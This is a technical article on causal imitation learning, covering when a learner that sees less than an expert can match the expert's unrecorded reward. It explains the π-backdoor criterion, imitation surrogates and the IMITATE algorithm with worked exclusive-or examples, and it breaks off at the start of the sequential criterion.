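# Causal imitation learning: learning from an expert who sees the world differently, when the reward is unknown

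## Learning from an expert who sees different things

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, learns how to act from recordings of an expert, an agent that already acts well. The expert may be a human driver, a drone pilot or another program. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the learner can observe to an action or to a probability for each possible action. Engineers use imitation mostly when they cannot specify what counts as success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is hard to specify but fairly easy to demonstrate.

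The expert and the learner often observe different things, although much of the theory of imitation learning assumes they observe the same things. For example, a driver watches brake lights that an overhead camera does not pick up, and an airline's pricing staff know about events that are never entered in the sales database. The learner can then copy everything visible in the recordings without error and still perform badly, and more recordings will not help. Causal imitation learning is the study of when this happens and what a learner can do about it, mainly using the mathematics of cause and effect.

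### Two ways to imitate

Behaviour cloning is the simpler method, and an old one: de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace it to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. It treats the recordings as an ordinary supervised-learning problem, in which each observation is an input and the expert's action at that moment is the right answer. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π_θ to minimise

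L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a | h, g) ]

where a is the recorded action, h is what the learner observes, g is the task, and the average runs over the demonstrations. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to what the expert did. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the minimum is the conditional distribution of the expert's action given the recorded inputs, P(x | z) in the notation used below. No measure of success enters anywhere. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) spells out what the method takes for granted, namely that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations are enough to infer the correct action in any given state.

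Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores situations and actions, and searches for the policy that collects the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward under which the expert's recorded behaviour would have been a good choice, then optimises a policy for that reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both cloning and IRL on the same dataset of state and action trajectories. Cloning fits action probabilities to the data directly, while IRL picks a reward from a class of candidates so that a near-optimal policy for it imitates the expert. The recordings alone cannot determine which reward to pick, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so IRL methods need some further principle to choose among the candidates.

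Either way, the learner works from a list of recorded inputs and assumes that the expert used the same list. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, identified this shared assumption and asked what happens to imitation without it. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, still describe it as the field's traditional premise. It can fail in ordinary situations. In an example from *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023), a learner must copy a driver without access to the speed limit. The driver goes fast on one road and slowly on the next, and nothing in the learner's data explains the difference.

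### Causal models, and what changes when the learner takes over

In the running example of Zhang and colleagues, drones film highway traffic, and an engineer wants to use the footage to learn a policy for a car's acceleration, X. The drones record Z, the speeds and positions of this car and the one in front. The human driver also watched L, the tail light of the front car, which the drones do not capture. The reward, Y, is the quality of the driving. It is latent because nobody recorded it or specified how to compute it.

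A structural causal model (SCM) fully specifies how such a situation arises. It consists of variables (here Z, L, X and Y), background factors from outside the model, a function for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Drawing values for the background factors and applying the functions in order produces one moment of traffic, and many such draws give the joint distribution of all the variables. The learner's data, written P(o), cover only the observed variables, which for the drone means P(x, z). One of the functions, f_X, describes how the expert chooses X.

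A causal diagram shows which variables in an SCM cause which. It has an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes, and a double-headed arrow between two variables that share a hidden cause among the background factors. It doesn't specify functions or probabilities, so many SCMs fit the same diagram. This makes diagrams usable in practice, because an engineer may well know that drivers react to tail lights without knowing by how much. The tail light is also an unobserved confounder, a variable missing from the learner's data that affects both the expert's action and something else that matters, here the reward.

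Handing control to the learner amounts to a small piece of surgery on the SCM. The operation do(π) deletes f_X, puts the learner's policy π in its place and leaves every other function alone. The resulting distribution is

P(v | do(π)) = Σ_u P(u) · π(x | pa\*) · ∏_{V ≠ X} P(v | pa_V, u_V)

where pa_V stands for the direct causes of V, u_V for its background factors, and pa\* for the learner's inputs, which cannot include consequences of the action. P(Y) describes the reward while the expert is driving, and P(Y | do(π)) the reward once the learner has the wheel. The second differs from an ordinary conditional probability. Among the moments when the driver braked, the light ahead was usually on, but making the car brake does not switch on the light ahead.

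Two variables in a diagram can carry information about each other only through an open path between them. Whether a path is open depends on its shape and on which variables are already known. In a chain, X → W → Y, the action X changes W, and W changes the reward Y. This makes X and Y related, but the relation disappears once W is held fixed. In a fork, X ← L → Y, the tail light L affects both the driver's action and the quality of the driving, which relates X and Y in addition to any effect of the action. Holding L fixed removes this extra relation, but a learner can't do that if it doesn't see L.

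Conditioning on a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, can open a path that was closed. Tagor and colleagues give the example of a simulated ant robot that walks through a maze. The expert sees which way the ant is facing, O, and chooses its joint movements X accordingly. The learner does not see O but has a noisy compass, W, which is affected by both the ant's orientation and an unseen wind, U. The wind also makes the goal Y harder or easier to reach, so the path is X ← O → W ← U → Y. If the learner ignores the compass, the path stays closed, because the ant's orientation is unrelated to the wind. If the learner uses the compass, the path opens. When the compass points east, an ant facing north implies a strong wind, while an ant facing east does not. A policy that uses the compass therefore depends on how movements and wind were related in the training recordings, and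 according to Tagor and colleagues, it steers the ant into walls when the wind changes.

A set of known variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, so they are independent given the set in every SCM that fits the diagram.

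### A perfect copy that scores one half

For the drone, Zhang and colleagues give a version in which every variable is 0 or 1. The sign ⊕ is exclusive-or, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so that a ⊕ a = 0 and ¬a = a ⊕ 1. Z and a background factor U are independent fair coins, and the rest follows from three lines:

L = Z ⊕ U

X = Z ⊕ ¬L

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

Substituting the second line into the third gives the expert's score, Y = (Z ⊕ L ⊕ 1) ⊕ Z ⊕ L. The two Zs cancel and so do the two Ls, leaving Y = 1. This driver never makes a mistake, so E[Y] = 1.

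Putting the first line into the second gives the behaviour as the drone records it. X = Z ⊕ (Z ⊕ U) ⊕ 1 = ¬U. Since U is a fair coin unrelated to Z, the driver's action looks like a coin toss whatever the traffic, and P(x | z) is one half for both actions. A perfect clone therefore tosses a coin of its own. Call the result X′. Its reward is Y = X′ ⊕ Z ⊕ L = X′ ⊕ U, and as X′ is independent of U this equals 1 half the time. So E[Y | do(π)] = 0.5. The four equally likely cases are:

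| Z | U | L | Expert's X | Expert's Y | Y if the clone picks 0 | Y if the clone picks 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No other way of using Z would help, because any policy that relies only on Z and its own randomness picks an action independent of U, which makes X′ ⊕ U a fair coin flip again. This includes any policy IRL might learn from the same inputs. An inspector with a second drone wouldn't notice anything wrong either, because expert and clone both produce each of the four combinations of X and Z a quarter of the time. The expert's action depended on U through the tail light, but the clone's does not, and this difference affects only the reward.

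The model is deliberately extreme. Exclusive-or makes Z useless for guessing L. On a real road, the speed of the front car and the gap to it reveal a lot about whether it is braking, so a clone would recover part of the loss. The example proves that perfectly cloning a perfect expert does not guarantee good performance, but it does not estimate how much performance is usually lost.

### What to aim for when nobody recorded the reward

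If the reward is missing from the data, the learner cannot avoid copying by computing E[Y | do(π)] for each candidate policy and keeping the best. Corollary 1 in Zhang and colleagues shows that the data and the diagram together never determine P(y | do(π)), however many recordings there are. The proof takes any SCM that fits the diagram and replaces the function and background distribution behind Y with different ones. This changes the value of the policy but leaves the distribution of the observed variables exactly the same. In the drone model, for example, one could replace Y by its opposite, ¬(X ⊕ Z ⊕ L). The footage would be identical, but the driver would now score 0 at every moment, and the coin-tossing clone would beat the driver with 0.5.

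The learner therefore needs an assumption about the reward from outside the data. The usual one is that the expert performs well enough, meaning that E[Y] ≥ τ for some satisfactory level τ. If the learner can find a policy π with E[Y | do(π)] = E[Y], its performance is also satisfactory, even though the value of E[Y] is unknown. The learner therefore aims to match the expert's expected reward rather than maximise its own.

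Zhang and colleagues turn this into a definition. Fix a causal diagram G and the set Π of policies that the learner is able to run. The expert's performance P(y) is imitable with respect to G and Π if some policy π in Π, uniquely computable from the observed distribution P(o), satisfies

P(y | do(π); M) = P(y; M) for every SCM M that fits G.

The match must hold for the whole distribution of the reward, not just its average. It must also hold in every SCM that fits, because the learner cannot tell which one is true and must compute π from the data and the diagram alone. One SCM in which no available policy matches the expert is enough to refute imitability. The tail-light model is such an SCM, so the expert's performance in the drone diagram is not imitable, even though cloning may happen to work on some roads.

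Matching the expert and evaluating a policy are separate problems. In the chain X → W → Y, with nothing else in the diagram, a learner can match the expert's score by reproducing how often the expert took each action, because Σ P(y | w) P(w | x) P(x), summed over x and w, is P(y). This works even when Y is missing from the data and the score therefore cannot be computed. If X and Y also have a hidden common cause, and Y does appear in the data, a standard formula called the front-door adjustment gives the value of every policy, but imitation can still fail. For example, when X = U, W = X and Y = U ⊕ ¬W, where U is a fair coin, the expert always scores 1 and every policy available to the learner scores 0.5 on average.

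In the same framework, Theorem 1 of the paper shows that plain behaviour cloning is safe if the learner's inputs include all direct causes of the expert's action and no double-headed arrow points into that action. The learner can then copy P(x | direct causes) and match the expert's reward distribution. This condition restates the old shared-inputs assumption in a form one can check on a diagram. A weaker condition, the π-backdoor criterion, covers some learners that see less than the expert did.

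### Three kinds of mismatch

The tail light is an expert-only variable, meaning that the expert saw and used it but the learner cannot see it. The literature also uses the language of confounding for two other situations, which need different treatment.

In one of them a disturbance escapes the expert too. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, describe a quadcopter pilot who tries to fly straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the craft to the left and goes on pushing, so in the recordings a craft that is already on the left tends to move further left. A clone may learn that as a rule, and then swerve more than the pilot ever did. Their equations make the source of the trouble visible. The recorded action is

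a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}

where π_E is the expert's policy, s_t the current state and u the noise. The earlier noise term u_{t−1} has already helped to produce s_t by way of the previous action, so it sits on both sides of the regression. Cloning estimates E[a | s], the average recorded action in state s. The learner should want E[a | do(s)], which is what the expert would do on average if someone placed them in that state. Here do(·) acts on the state instead of on the policy, but the idea is the same surgery.

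This is hidden noise. A learner should filter out the wind, which was not a reason for acting, but should recover as much as possible of an expert-only variable like the tail light, which was a good reason for the driver's action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) illustrates both with airline ticket pricing. Staff set a profit margin using expert-only variables, the seasonal patterns and outside events that are missing from the dataset. The final price also depends on hidden noise, in this case operating costs that the staff do not know when they set the margin. Shao and colleagues report that, in a toy environment modelled on this example, algorithms that do not distinguish the two fail to imitate the expert correctly.

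In the remaining case, nothing is hidden from the learner. De Haan and colleagues imagine two clones of a driver, one trained on images of the road and the dashboard, the other on the same images with the dashboard masked. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes. The clone that can see it learns to brake when the indicator is on, achieves low training error, and drives badly, while the clone with the masked view drives well. Unlike the brake light ahead of the driver in the drone example, which is a hidden cause of braking, the indicator is a visible effect of it. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments where they added the previous action to the learner's inputs. In the video game Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but earned less reward.

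Researchers disagree about whether this last case is confounding at all. De Haan and colleagues treat it as a causal problem in which the previous state and action are the confounder. Swamy and colleagues, who credit the point to Spencer and co-authors, object that the learner in these examples observes everything that influenced the expert, so nothing is confounded. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those the learner meets when it acts. Shao and colleagues show that the dashboard case can be described with a hidden confounder, the hazard that made the driver brake, but they too treat the practical problem as a different one. The distinction matters when repairing a failing learner, because giving it more of what the expert saw cures the tail-light problem, while giving it more inputs is what caused the dashboard problem. Real systems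 may well have several of these problems at once, as the ant robot does with its unseen orientation, its wind and its misleading compass.

Researchers have proposed five approaches. One chooses the learner's inputs with a causal diagram, and another infers the expert's reward under such a diagram. A third reconstructs what the expert saw from history or interaction, a fourth removes hidden noise with instrumental variables, and a fifth keeps the expert's judgement available while the system runs. Advocates of these approaches disagree about whether the causal model can be learned from the expert's behaviour, whether hidden information is what makes imitators fail, whether it can be detected in time, and when a learner should act differently from the expert.

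## Using a causal diagram to choose what to imitate from

*Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) studied a problem similar to the drone example shortly before Zhang and colleagues did. It distinguishes between the expert's sensors, the sensors that record the expert, and the learner's own sensors, and calls any difference between them sensor shift. Its main example also uses drone footage of a highway. A car in the slower lane signals that it is about to pull out, and the driver behind it in the fast lane brakes. The drone does not record the indicator light, so a learner that copies the recorded action frequencies speeds up and slows down at random, whether or not the other car is pulling out.

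Their remedy is to treat the recording as a distorted version of what the expert saw and to undo the distortion. Let e be the expert's sensor reading, r the recorded reading and a the action. Then

P(a, r) = Σ_e P(r | e) · P(a, e)

The left side comes from the data. If the engineer also knows P(r | e), these are linear equations for the unknown P(a, e), and dividing the solution by P(e) gives the expert's policy. When r has as many possible values as e and the equations are independent, the engineer can solve them by inverting one matrix. When the recordings omit a signal entirely, as with the indicator light, many solutions fit and the method returns all of them. In a simulation of the highway scene, Etesami and Geiger had to add a rule about how a driver should react to the indicator to get a single policy.

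This approach needs a lot of prior knowledge. The engineer must know the characteristics of the sensors. It assumes that the data include the outcome of each action, and that an action taken in the same state has the same effect for the learner as for the expert. The exact result for imitation also requires the learner to have the same sensors as the expert, so the learner's car must detect indicator lights even though the drone could not. Etesami and Geiger offer approximations for other cases.

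Zhang and colleagues need neither the sensor characteristics nor the recorded outcomes. They rely on a causal diagram instead.

### The π-backdoor criterion

Take a diagram G with an action X, a latent reward Y and a list of variables that the learner may use as inputs, none of which is an effect of X. Zhang and colleagues write this list as Pa(Π). Now delete every arrow that leaves X. The action can no longer influence the reward, so any open path that remains between them is non-causal. A set of variables Z satisfies the π-backdoor criterion if

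Z ⊆ Pa(Π) and Z d-separates X from Y in the diagram without the arrows leaving X.

This condition means that the learner can observe everything in Z and that Z blocks every non-causal path between action and reward. Zhang and colleagues call it the imitation backdoor in an earlier technical report.

Zhang and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists. When it does, the policy π(x | z) = P(x | z) matches the expert's reward distribution. The learner therefore still uses behaviour cloning, and the diagram only determines whether it should clone and from which inputs.

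In the drone diagram, the path X ← L → Y runs through the tail light L, which the learner cannot see, so no π-backdoor set exists. An engineer who trusts the diagram should not deploy a clone trained on that footage. If the tail light instead affected what the driver does but had no direct effect on the quality of the driving, the remaining non-causal paths would all pass through Z, the recorded speeds and positions, and {Z} would satisfy the criterion. A clone trained on the footage would then match the driver's performance, even without seeing the tail light that the driver used.

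The right inputs may include a variable the expert never looked at. If a hidden variable L affects the reward Y only through a recorded variable W, as in X ← L → W → Y, then W blocks the path and the learner should copy P(x | w). The inputs need to block the link between the expert's reasons and the reward, which they can do without matching what the expert saw.

*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* proves that it is enough to test one set, which contains all available inputs that are direct or indirect causes of X or Y. If this set fails, every other set fails too, so there is no need to search through all the subsets, whose number doubles with each new input. Deciding whether any set works therefore takes one d-separation test, for which fast algorithms exist. A smaller admissible set is often preferable, however, because the learner can estimate P(x | z) from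 less data. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to several actions in a row.

### Why the criterion is both sufficient and necessary

For sufficiency, start with the expert's reward distribution and split it up by the values of Z and X:

P(y) = Σ P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z) = Σ P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | do(x), z)

where the sums run over x and z. The second equality holds because Z blocks all the non-causal paths, so that among moments with the same z, observing the action x is as informative about the reward as forcing it. When the learner is in control, the distribution is

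P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) · π(x | z) · P(y | do(x), z)

The two are equal if π(x | z) = P(x | z). The learner cannot compute the last factor, because the data do not contain Y, but it doesn't need to, since the same factor appears in both expressions.

For necessity, Zhang and colleagues show that if no π-backdoor set exists, there is an SCM that fits the diagram in which the expert always succeeds and every available policy succeeds half the time. A small case shows how the construction works. Suppose X and Z share a hidden cause U₁, Z and Y share another hidden cause U₂, and both X and Z affect Y. The learner can see Z. It should not ignore Z, because the path X ← U₁ → Z → Y would then be open. But Z is also a collider, so using it opens X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y. Now let U₁ and U₂ be independent fair coins, and let

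X = U₁

Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ U₂

Each coin enters Y twice and cancels, so Y = 0, which counts as success, whenever the expert acts. If the learner picks X′, it replaces one copy of U₁, and Y = X′ ⊕ U₁. The learner would have to know U₁ to succeed reliably, but Z gives no information about U₁ because the other coin randomizes it. Every policy therefore succeeds half the time.

The general proof reduces any diagram that fails the test to a longer version of this one. It first removes the variables that the learner cannot use and replaces the connections through them with arrows, using double-headed arrows for shared hidden causes. If no π-backdoor set exists, the simplified diagram contains a chain of double-headed arrows from X to Y, and every variable between them is an input that also affects Y. The proof then removes arrows until each variable has only one route to Y, assigns a fair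 coin flip to each double-headed arrow, and sets every variable to the exclusive-or of its causes. While the expert acts, each coin flip reaches Y by exactly two routes, so it cancels out. When the learner acts instead, one coin flip no longer cancels, and the learner cannot determine its value from the inputs.

### How an extra input can do harm

Giving an imitation learner every recorded variable can violate the π-backdoor criterion, even though additional inputs often make predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a variant of the highway scene with another car on the left. The drone records the front car's velocity Z, the driver's own velocity X (the action), and whether the left-hand car brakes, W. A hidden variable L affects both the driver and the left-hand car, and the weather U, also hidden, affects the left-hand car and the reward Y. This makes W a collider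 on the path X ← L → W ← U → Y. The set {Z} satisfies the π-backdoor criterion, but {Z, W} does not.

The harm is easiest to see in a simpler model that Zhang and colleagues used to design the experiment. This model omits Z, and all its variables are binary. L and U independently equal 1 with probability 0.62. The left-hand car brakes if both are 1, the expert sets X = L, and the reward is Y = X ⊕ U, so an action succeeds if it differs from U. The expert, who does not know the weather, succeeds 47% of the time. A learner that ignores W and sets X = 1 with probability 0.62 does equally well.

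A learner that copies P(x | w) always picks 1 when W = 1, and picks 1 with probability 0.38 when W = 0. But W = 1 occurs only when U = 1, so this learner picks 1 more often in the weather in which 1 fails. The expert also fails whenever W = 1, but makes up for it when W = 0 by picking 1 only if U = 0. The learner's random choices when W = 0 don't depend on U, and its success rate falls to 29%.

In the full experiment, Zhang and colleagues took real velocities from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of highway traffic, and added artificial versions of L, U, W and the reward. They trained the policies with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network generates samples and another learns to tell them from real data. They then measured the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability, between each learner's reward distribution and the expert's. The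 distance was 0.0018 for the learner that copied from {Z} and 0.2937 for the one that copied from {Z, W}. Both learners reproduced the distribution of the driver's velocities well, so an engineer who compared only velocities would not have noticed the difference in reward.

The result proves that a predictive input can ruin an imitator's performance. The 0.29 figure doesn't estimate the usual damage, because Zhang and colleagues found the underlying binary model with an automated search for mechanisms that make the extra input as harmful as possible.

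### When the criterion fails but the data help

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the diagram determine it. The π-backdoor criterion shows why a policy's value can be identifiable when the expert is not imitable, and vice versa. In the chain X → W → Y, removing the arrow out of X leaves nothing connecting X and Y, so the empty set satisfies the criterion whether or not Y is in the data. The second diagram adds a hidden common cause of X and Y. No input can block the path through that cause, even when Y is recorded and the front-door formula identifies the value of every policy.

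Even so, a learner in the second diagram can compute how well each of its policies would do, and one of them may do exactly as well as the expert. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance practically imitable if a policy computable from the data matches it in every SCM that fits the diagram and produces the observed distribution P(o). Ordinary imitability is stricter because it requires a method that works whatever the observed distribution is. Anything imitable is therefore practically imitable, but the reverse is not true.

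Their example has three independent background factors, with P(U_X = 1) = P(U_Y = 1) = 0.9 and P(U_W = 1) = 0.1, and the functions

X = U_X ⊕ U_Y

W = X ⊕ U_W

Y = W ⊕ U_Y

While the expert acts, U_Y cancels and Y = U_X ⊕ U_W. This equals 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The learner doesn't know the functions, but it can find the effect of its own actions with the front-door formula:

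P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) · P(x′)

The inner sum averages over the expert's actions, which removes the influence of the hidden U_Y. In this model the expert picks X = 0 in 82% of cases, and the recorded frequencies of Y = 1 are:

| Value of W | Y = 1 when X = 0 | Y = 1 when X = 1 | Average, weighted by P(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.500 | 0.10 |

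If the learner always sets X = 0, then W = 0 in 90% of cases, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.82. The learner therefore matches the expert's score without copying the expert's behaviour. A clone that copied the expert's action frequencies would choose X = 1 in 18% of cases. That action succeeds only 18% of the time, so the clone's overall score would be lower, at about 0.70.

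Usually no single action gives the right score, and the learner has to mix actions. If it picks X = 1 with probability α, then α must satisfy

α · P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) + (1 − α) · P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = P(Y = 1)

If the solution lies between 0 and 1, the learner has its policy. Otherwise, the expert did better or worse than any mixture can, and this method cannot produce a policy. Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 random binary front-door models and found that about half were practically imitable.

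### Surrogates, imitation instruments and the IMITATE algorithm

The calculation above needs Y in the data, but Y is usually unrecorded in imitation learning. The learner can instead match the expert's distribution of some recorded variable through which the action affects the reward. In an example from *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, a company sets a price, the price affects sales, and sales determine profit. If the learner's prices lead to the same distribution of sales as the expert's did, they also lead to the same distribution of profit, even if no one recorded profit.

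Zhang and colleagues call such a set of variables S an imitation surrogate. To test for one, add the arrows from the learner's inputs to X to the diagram, and then add a new variable X̂ with an arrow into X. One can think of X̂ as a switch for who chooses the action. S is a surrogate if it d-separates X̂ from Y. Once S is known, who chose the action then makes no difference to the reward, so that

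P(y | do(π)) = Σ_s P(y | s) · P(s | do(π))

Any policy with P(s | do(π)) = P(s) therefore gives P(y | do(π)) = P(y), even though P(y | s) is unknown.

A surrogate is useful only if the learner can work out how its own policies would affect the surrogate. In the pricing example, hidden demand affects both the expert's prices and the sales, so the diagram and the data do not generally determine what sales a new pricing policy would produce. Restricting the policy sometimes helps. Zhang and colleagues describe a diagram in which the input Z is a collider, and the front-door formula identifies P(s | do(π)) only for policies that ignore Z. They use the term "imitation instrument" for a surrogate paired with a restricted set of policies for which its distribution is identifiable. Imitation instruments differ from the instrumental variables used against hidden noise.

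Their algorithm IMITATE searches for an instrument and then for a policy. It takes the diagram, the learner's possible inputs and the observed distribution, and proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the subsets of inputs for which the effect of every policy on Y would be identifiable if Y were in the data. Only these can be part of an instrument. The search starts with policies that use no inputs, adds inputs one at a time and abandons a branch as soon as identifiability fails, since further inputs cannot restore it.
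2. For each subset, it lists the surrogates that are minimal, meaning that no smaller part of them is also a surrogate. Larger ones are unnecessary, because a policy that matches the distribution of a set also matches the distribution of every part of it.
3. For each surrogate S, it checks whether P(s | do(π)) is identifiable for policies that use the chosen inputs. If so, it has found an instrument.
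4. It tries to solve P(s | do(π)) = P(s) for such a policy, and returns the solution if there is one. Otherwise it moves on to the next surrogate or the next subset of inputs.
5. If it runs out of candidates, it reports failure.

Zhang and colleagues prove that any policy the algorithm returns matches the expert's reward distribution, but not that the algorithm finds such a policy whenever one exists. A matching policy may therefore exist even when the algorithm reports failure.

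### Fitting a neural SCM to the demonstrations

With a few binary variables, step 4 means solving linear equations like the one for α. It is much harder when a variable is an image, because the front-door formula would then require a sum over all possible images. Zhang and colleagues avoid this sum by training a neural SCM. If P(s | do(π)) is identifiable, it has the same value in every SCM that fits both the diagram and the data, so the learner can build any such SCM and test policies in it. The functions in this SCM may be quite different from the real ones, but the value it gives for P(s | do(π)) will still be correct.

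Each recorded variable has its own neural network, which receives the variable's direct causes and random numbers as inputs. If two variables share a hidden cause in the diagram, their networks receive the same random numbers. GAN training adjusts the networks until their joint output is hard to distinguish from the demonstrations. The engineer then replaces the network for X with an untrained policy network and leaves the others unchanged, which carries out the operation do(π) inside the fitted model. A second round of GAN training adjusts the policy until the model generates values of S that look like those in the demonstrations.

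Zhang and colleagues tested this on a front-door diagram, X → W → S → Y, with a hidden common cause of X and S. All the variables were binary except W, which was a 784-pixel image of a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST dataset. The learner observed X, W and S but not the reward Y. The L1 distance from the expert's reward distribution was 0.0634 for the causal method and 0.1900 for a clone that copied P(x). They discarded 3 of the 16 repeated runs reported in the appendix because the network that generates the images had collapsed during training. The test shows that the method can handle a high-dimensional variable, though with noticeable error. However, the learner was given the correct diagram, and the image carried only one bit of relevant information.

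### Is exact matching too much to ask?

An engineer might object that imitability is too strict a standard, because one artificial model built from exclusive-or functions can rule out a clone that might drive well on real roads.

Zhang and colleagues' simulations give this objection some support. In the random front-door models where a matching policy existed, the L1 distance from the expert's reward distribution averaged only 0.0147 for naive cloning and 0.0016 for the causal method. When they trained policies on 100 random models in which no exact match was possible, the average error in the probability of success was about 0.02. The large failures came from models that the researchers had chosen to produce them. Tagor and colleagues also find the criterion useful when its guarantee no longer holds. They argue that in the ant maze, a policy that copies from position, joint angles and velocities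 but leaves out the misleading compass can still approximate the expert without seeing which way the ant is facing.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a weaker standard, under which a policy imitates the expert if its expected reward is at least as high as the expert's. The learner may then do better than the expert, and the whole distribution no longer has to match. But if the learner knows only the diagram and the data, imitation still cannot be guaranteed for any diagram that fails the π-backdoor criterion. In the SCM from the necessity proof, the expert always succeeds and the learner succeeds half the time, so the learner fails the weaker standard too. The criterion is strict because the policy must work in every compatible SCM.

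Further knowledge can reduce the number of compatible SCMs. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* considers links that are absent in certain situations. In heavy traffic, for example, a driver's speed no longer depends on the speed limit, so a learner that doesn't know the limit can still imitate the driver there. With such knowledge, imitation no longer requires a π-backdoor set for the whole diagram. In a simulated pricing problem with neither a π-backdoor set nor a surrogate, the paper's algorithm achieved an average reward of 1.358, compared with 1.367 for the expert and about 1.19 for two simple clones. However, deciding whether imitation is possible becomes NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to be fast in every case.

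The strict standard provides a guarantee that an engineer can check before the learner acts, without knowing the reward or how strongly any variable affects another. An average over random models cannot replace this guarantee, because nobody knows whether a real highway resembles a typical random model. Matching the expert's full reward distribution also prevents the learner from having very bad drives more often than the expert, which could happen if it matched only the average.

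The guarantee depends on the diagram being correct, however. The two versions of the drone example differ in a single arrow, from the tail light to the reward. The clone is as good as the driver without this arrow, but the engineer should not deploy it if the arrow is present. Because the footage contains neither the tail light nor the reward, the engineer cannot use it to determine which version is right and has to know this from another source.

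## Diagrams for several decisions in a row

The π-backdoor criterion covers one action, but a driver takes many, and each changes the situation for the next. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, by Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, extends the criterion to sequences of actions.

They start with a single decision that shows how much can depend on one sensor. A driver reacts to car horns, H, which a self-driving car without a microphone cannot hear. The car's cameras record the traffic in front, F, behind, B, and to the side, S. All three are independent fair coins, and

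H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S

X = H

Y = ¬X ⊕ F ⊕ B ⊕ S

The driver always scores 1, and the learner can too without hearing anything, because the three camera views together determine the horn. A clone trained on {F, B, S} learns X = F ⊕ B ⊕ S, and this set satisfies the π-backdoor criterion. If the car has no side camera, F and B give no information about the horn, because S is a fair coin flip independent of both, so any policy that uses only F and B scores 0.5.

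### Why the learner cannot treat each decision separately

In 1995, Pearl and Robins developed a backdoor criterion for sequences of actions, to evaluate plans from observational data. Let X₁, …, X_n be the actions in time order, and let Z_i be a set of variables known before X_i. These sets satisfy the ordinary sequential backdoor criterion if, for every i, the earlier actions and Z₁, …, Z_i together d-separate X_i from Y after we remove from the diagram the arrows leaving X_i and the arrows entering later actions.

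This is not enough for imitation, as Kumor and colleagues show with a counterexample. The variables occur in the order X₁, Z, X₂, Y, and the hidden factors U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coins:

X₁ = U₁

Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂

X₂ = Z

Y = ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂)

Substituting the first three lines into the fourth gives Y = ¬(U₁ ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂ ⊕ U₂) = 1, so the expert never fails. Both actions also pass the ordinary test, with no inputs for X₁ and {Z} for X₂. The collider Z closes the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y as long as Z₁ is empty. Z is the only cause of X₂, so holding Z fixed blocks every non-causal path from X₂.

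The learner must choose its first action, X₁′, before it sees Z and without knowing U₁. To succeed, its second action must equal X₁′ ⊕ U₂, but the learner can't work out U₂ from Z without knowing U₁. In the recordings, the expert's first action reveals U₁, so X₁ ⊕ Z = U₂. The learner's own first action contains no information about U₁, so every policy scores 0.5.

The ordinary test misses this because it deletes the arrow from Z to X₂ when checking X₁. Deleting it is correct for a plan that fixes X₂ in advance, but an imitator's second action responds to Z, so the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y stays open. The learner could close this path by ignoring Z, but then X₂ would fail the test, because X₂ ← Z ← U₂ → Y would be open.

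Applying the single-decision criterion to each action separately, while assuming that the expert keeps control of the others, can rule out imitation when it is possible. Suppose a driver's mood, U, affects two actions, X₁ and X₂, both actions affect the reward, Y, and there is nothing else in the diagram. A learner that controls only X₁ cannot be sure of matching the expert, because the path X₁ ← U → X₂ → Y is open and no input is available to block it. A learner that controls both actions can draw X₁ from P(x₁) and X₂ from P(x₂ | x₁). It then produces each combination of actions as often as the expert did, and therefore the same distribution of rewards.

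### The sequential π-backdoor criterion

Kumor and colleagues test each action in a modified diagram in which the learner has already taken over all the later ones. The engineer first proposes a set Z_i for every action, using only variables that the learner observes before that action. The diagram for testing X_i, written G′_i, then takes three steps to build:

1. Start with the original diagram G.
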